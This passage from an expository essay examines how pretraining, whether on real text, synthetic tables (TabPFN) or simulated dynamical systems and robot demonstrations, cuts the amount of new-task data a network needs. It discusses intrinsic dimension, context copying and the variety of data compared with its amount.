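Both methods move most of the data requirement to an earlier stage. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn everything about a task from its examples, including regularities that many tasks share. After pretraining, the network only has to learn what is specific to the new task from the new examples. Pretraining therefore acts as an inductive bias that comes from data instead of the network's design.

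Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how little fine-tuning has to change. They restricted the parameters to

θ = θ_0 + P·z

where θ_0 contains the pretrained parameters, P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only z, a short list of numbers. They looked for the shortest z that reached 90 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters, 200 numbers were enough on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The test has about 3,700 training pairs, but RoBERTa had already trained on 160 gigabytes of text. The longer a model had pretrained, the fewer numbers it tended to need.

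Aghajanyan and colleagues call this length an intrinsic dimension, but it is not the dimension d of a data manifold. It is the number of directions in which the parameters have to move from a particular pretrained starting point, while d is the number of coordinates that describe the inputs. Suppose a network already separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones but gives each group the wrong label. Changing one number could fix that, however many coordinates it takes to describe a review. Conversely, the winding curve of Kiani and colleagues is one-dimensional but still very hard to learn. The figure of 200 is therefore not evidence that text has a low dimension, and it cannot be used as d in the formula 2/(2 + d).

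### Small tables after 100 million synthetic ones

TabPFN is a Transformer for tables, such as a spreadsheet with one patient per row and a diagnosis to predict in the last column. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues present its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). According to the paper, gradient-boosted decision trees had been the leading method for such data for 20 years. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

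TabPFN is pretrained on tables generated by a program that draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each column from its causes plus noise, and picks one column as the target. Each training step splits a table into context rows, which include their target values, and query rows, whose target values the Transformer must predict (*TabClustPFN*, 2026). When someone later uses the model on their own table, the rows with known target values serve as the context, and the Transformer predicts the missing values without further training.

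This procedure approximates a calculation from Bayesian statistics. For a table D and a new row x, the ideal prediction is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D)

where the sum runs over all the rules φ that the program could have used. Each rule counts in proportion to how often the program produces it and how well it fits D. If the program often produces rules like the real one, a few rows are enough to single out good candidates. If it never produces them, the network has no good reason to favour them.

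The second version matches or beats carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on small and medium tables, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). The result does not hold everywhere, as the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) indicates.

TabPFN works with small datasets after being pretrained on a very large number of synthetic tables. Frank Hutter, one of its developers, says in a University of Freiburg statement that it "requires few resources and data", which is true for the user. The first version accepted at most 1,000 rows, and the second about 10,000. *TabClustPFN* puts the pretraining at about 130 million synthetic tables, and *Better Than Trees for Tabular Data* gives 100 million. Even at 100 rows per table, the lower figure would mean 10 billion rows.

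The limit on table size has since risen quickly. *TabPFN-3*, from the developers' company, Prior Labs, describes a version for tables of up to a million rows, still pretrained only on synthetic tables. However, *TabICLv2* (2026) cites evidence that further pretraining on real tables improves TabPFN's second version, so the synthetic tables had probably missed some patterns that real ones contain.

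### Simulated and real pendulums

An early attempt to do the same for physical systems came in December 2024 from Ziegler, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *On Foundation Models for Dynamical Systems from Purely Synthetic Data*. They generated random smooth functions f and turned each into a trajectory with small steps:

x_(k+1) = x_k + Δt · f(x_k)

They pretrained a Transformer with 3.4 million parameters on these trajectories. They then fine-tuned it on 400, 2,000 or 20,000 trajectories from either a cart-pole (a pole hinged to a sliding cart) or a Furuta pendulum (a pendulum hanging from a motor-driven rotating arm).

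In simulation, the fine-tuned network predicted the cart-pole's motion better than linear regression, a feedforward network and a smaller Transformer without pretraining. Its lead over the smaller Transformer was clearest when data were scarce. On the real machines, the fine-tuned network was also the most consistent from run to run. With all 20,000 cart-pole trajectories, the smaller Transformer's best run was slightly better, but its typical run was still worse.

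Without fine-tuning, the network did poorly on the real machines. It had been pretrained on synthetic systems that moved freely, but motors drove the real machines, so pretraining had taught it nothing about the effect of a motor. It is also unclear whether pretraining caused the improvement, because the Transformer without pretraining was smaller, with only about 200,000 parameters. A network of equal size without pretraining would have been a better control. Ziegler and colleagues do not state how many synthetic trajectories they used for pretraining.

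In *RoboMorph*, Bianchi Bazzi, Shahid and colleagues (2024) used in-context learning to predict the motion of a simulated robot arm. Each batch of simulations contained more than 3,000 versions of the arm with different dynamics, and the network received 200 time steps (a little over three seconds) from a new version. For a new type of movement, 2.5 hours of fine-tuning gave a fit of 96 out of 100 on one coordinate, compared with 89 after nine hours of training from scratch. These figures show a reduction in training time, which may differ from the reduction in data.

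Controlling a machine is harder than predicting it, because small errors push the machine into states that were absent from the network's training data. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, trained a Transformer on 640,000 simulated sequences in which an expert controller swung up and balanced cart-poles of varying mass and length. For each new cart-pole, the Transformer received 50 steps (1.25 seconds) of free motion as context before taking control. It stabilised 86 percent of new cart-poles from the training range. A fixed controller designed for the average cart-pole stabilised 78 percent, so the 50 steps of context and the 640,000 sequences together produced a fairly modest improvement.

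The content of the pretraining data mattered a great deal. When Smith and colleagues removed random disturbances from the expert's demonstrations, the success rate fell from 86 to 5 percent because the network had trained on too few examples of recovering from an error. An LSTM trained on the same sequences performed about as well as the Transformer overall, so learning a new system from a short context is not unique to attention.

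### More systems or more data per system

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) pretrained a Transformer to forecast chaotic systems it had never seen. They started from 129 known systems, changed their constants at random, and joined pairs so that one system drove the other. After discarding combinations that settled down, grew without bound or repeated themselves, they had about 20,000 new chaotic systems. They set aside 20 of the original systems, and all systems derived from them, for testing.

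Panda has 21 million parameters and receives 512 points, about five oscillations, from a new system. Across 9,300 test systems, its short-term forecasts were better than those of several other pretrained networks. One of these was a version of Chronos, a general forecasting Transformer, that Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same synthetic systems. Panda also beat that version on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits.

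One experiment compared eight training sets of equal size to find out what kind of data helped. The sets ranged from one trajectory from each of about 20,000 systems to 128 trajectories from each of about 156 systems. Each trajectory had 4,096 points, so every set held about 82 million points. The error on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose.

Lai and colleagues explain that more trajectories on one attractor eventually add little information about its overall shape, while a new system has a new shape. The number of data points does not capture this difference. They held the total amount of data fixed, so the experiment does not show how error changes with it.

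Panda's weakness is long forecasts, which tend to settle toward the average. Lai and colleagues measured the mismatch between the last 2,048 points of very long forecasts and the true attractors. It was 15.3 for Panda, 7.0 for the fine-tuned Chronos and 3.5 for DynaMix, a pretrained recurrent network. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* describes the same problem on the food chain, where Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could not reproduce the long-term motion.

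### Copying from the context

A network that forecasts a new system from 512 points may be using them in a very simple way. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested a method that involves no training. It finds the earlier stretch of the series most similar to the last few readings and copies what came next.

Zhang and Gilpin compared a method that copies from its context with six pretrained forecasters on 135 chaotic systems. Five of the six had trained on collections of up to hundreds of billions of data points. With 512 points of context, the copying method gave more accurate forecasts than all six and reproduced the attractors better. Chronos, which also often copies from its context, did better than the copying method when the context was short. On four further datasets, the copying method ranked near the top on all four, but two pretrained Transformers had slightly lower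 errors on turbulent flow. Zhang and Gilpin did not test Panda.

Copying also gives the low-dimensional argument a simple test. By the nearest-neighbour argument of Bahri and colleagues, applied to L points of context on an attractor of dimension d instead of a training set, the error one step ahead should follow

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

Halving the error in a d-dimensional system takes 2^d times as much context, which is 4 times as much in two dimensions and 64 times as much in six. Zhang and Gilpin measured the exponent relating error to context length for each system and compared it with 1/d. The rank correlation was about 0.85, where 1 would mean that both quantities put the systems in the same order.

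The result supports the claim that low-dimensional problems need little data, but it doesn't show that Transformers are the reason. Where copying does as well as a pretrained network, the small amount of new data was enough without pretraining.

### Training on one system and testing on another

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, pretrained a Transformer on one variable of a single chaotic system, sorting the readings into 100 bins. The Transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer. They then gave the model up to 512 readings from a different system, and repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of systems. The forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average. Errors were larger when the two systems differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 500 pairs.

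Early in training, the error on the new system fell, rose and fell again, while the error on the original system followed a different course. Training longer on one system therefore does not steadily improve performance on others, and a network can lose some of its general method as it learns the details of its training system.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the network estimates a transfer operator, here a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. As Takens' theorem suggests, the network first combines several successive readings to identify the state. It then uses how often one combination followed another in the context, whereas copying relies on a single matching stretch of the context.

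Bao and colleagues trained networks on three-variable systems and tested them on Lorenz-96, a simplified weather model, with between 3 and 25 variables, to see how the method changes with dimension. For each version, they found the Markov chain that best matched the network's predictions. A Markov chain predicts from a fixed number of past readings, and that number rose in proportion to the attractor's dimension, although the network received only one variable. The network had adapted to a more complicated system without retraining, but they do not report accuracy at each dimension, so this does not show that its forecasts stayed good.

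Their theory gives a reason to expect trouble in high dimensions. If a combination of readings occurs N times in the context and M different states can follow it, the expected error in its row of the table is about

(M − 1) / (2N)

Doubling the context doubles N and halves the error, whatever the dimension. But more dimensions require longer combinations of readings. With 100 bins, there are 10,000 possible pairs and a million possible triples. Even if the system visits only a small share of them, each combination soon becomes rare in a context of 512 readings. A higher dimension would then require more context without changing the exponent.

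| Source | Earlier data | Data from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 160 gigabytes of text | about 3,700 sentence pairs |
| TabPFN, second version | 100 to 130 million synthetic tables | up to about 10,000 rows |
| Ziegler and colleagues | synthetic trajectories, number not stated | 400 to 20,000 trajectories |
| Smith and colleagues, cart-pole | 640,000 simulated sequences | 50 steps |
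| Lai and colleagues, test of variety | 82 million points | 512 points |
| Bao and colleagues | one system | up to 512 readings |
| Zhang and Gilpin, copying | none | 512 points in the main test |

### Robots and demonstrations

The disagreement over data is sharpest in robotics, where examples are expensive to collect. Marshall and Barron argue that Transformers need vast amounts of data because their inductive biases are weak. Developers usually pretrain a network on internet-scale data and then specialise it, but robot recordings for the second stage are scarce. Marshall and Barron contrast this approach with the honeybee, which has fewer than a million neurons and can find its way around after about twenty minutes of structured flight near the hive.

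The bee's data can also be counted in two ways, with or without its evolutionary history. Marshall and Barron themselves write that evolution "pretrained" animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, and they conclude that engineers should copy the resulting structure instead of repeating the process. They have a stake in that conclusion, since they favor insect-inspired design in the paper and Marshall also works for Opteran Technologies.

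The main counterexamples to the claim that a Transformer always needs a vast robot dataset come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy human demonstrations. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer to control two robot arms. It learned delicate tasks, such as slotting a battery into place, with 80 to 90 percent success from about ten minutes of demonstrations, typically 50 attempts. But each network learned one task in one setting, which is far from the general autonomy that Marshall and Barron have in mind.

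Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) used more than 40,000 demonstrations in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* to study how robots can learn to work in many settings rather than one. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping much. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for about 90 percent success in new environments on each of two tasks. These demonstrations were not the robot's only data either, because its vision network had already been through large-scale pretraining on images.

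The variety of the data therefore mattered more than the amount, as it did for Panda. Fifty demonstrations may cover most of what happens at one table, but recording a thousand there would provide little information about other kitchens. Marshall and Barron could still be right about what a robot that works everywhere would require, though neither imitation study measures this.

### Examples that cost only computing time

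TabPFN needs an enormous number of simulated examples but very few real measurements, and only the measurements are scarce. Marshall and Barron say that simulation merely exchanges experimental time for computing time, although they accept that computing time is easier to scale. For someone with 200 patients and no way to recruit more, that exchange is the whole benefit.

The large numbers of synthetic examples used also provide little evidence of how many are needed. Once a generator exists, producing another million examples takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason to test whether fewer would be enough. Researchers could estimate the minimum fairly by retraining TabPFN on progressively fewer synthetic tables and recording when its accuracy on real ones begins to fall.

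Synthetic examples still depend on real-world knowledge, because someone has to know enough to write the generator. The generator's omissions carry over to the network, as the missing motors did for Ziegler and colleagues. Synthetic pretraining is therefore most useful where people understand the general form of a problem but not the particular case. That description fits pendulums well but not English, where Stern and colleagues' artificial brackets stopped helping once there was enough real text.
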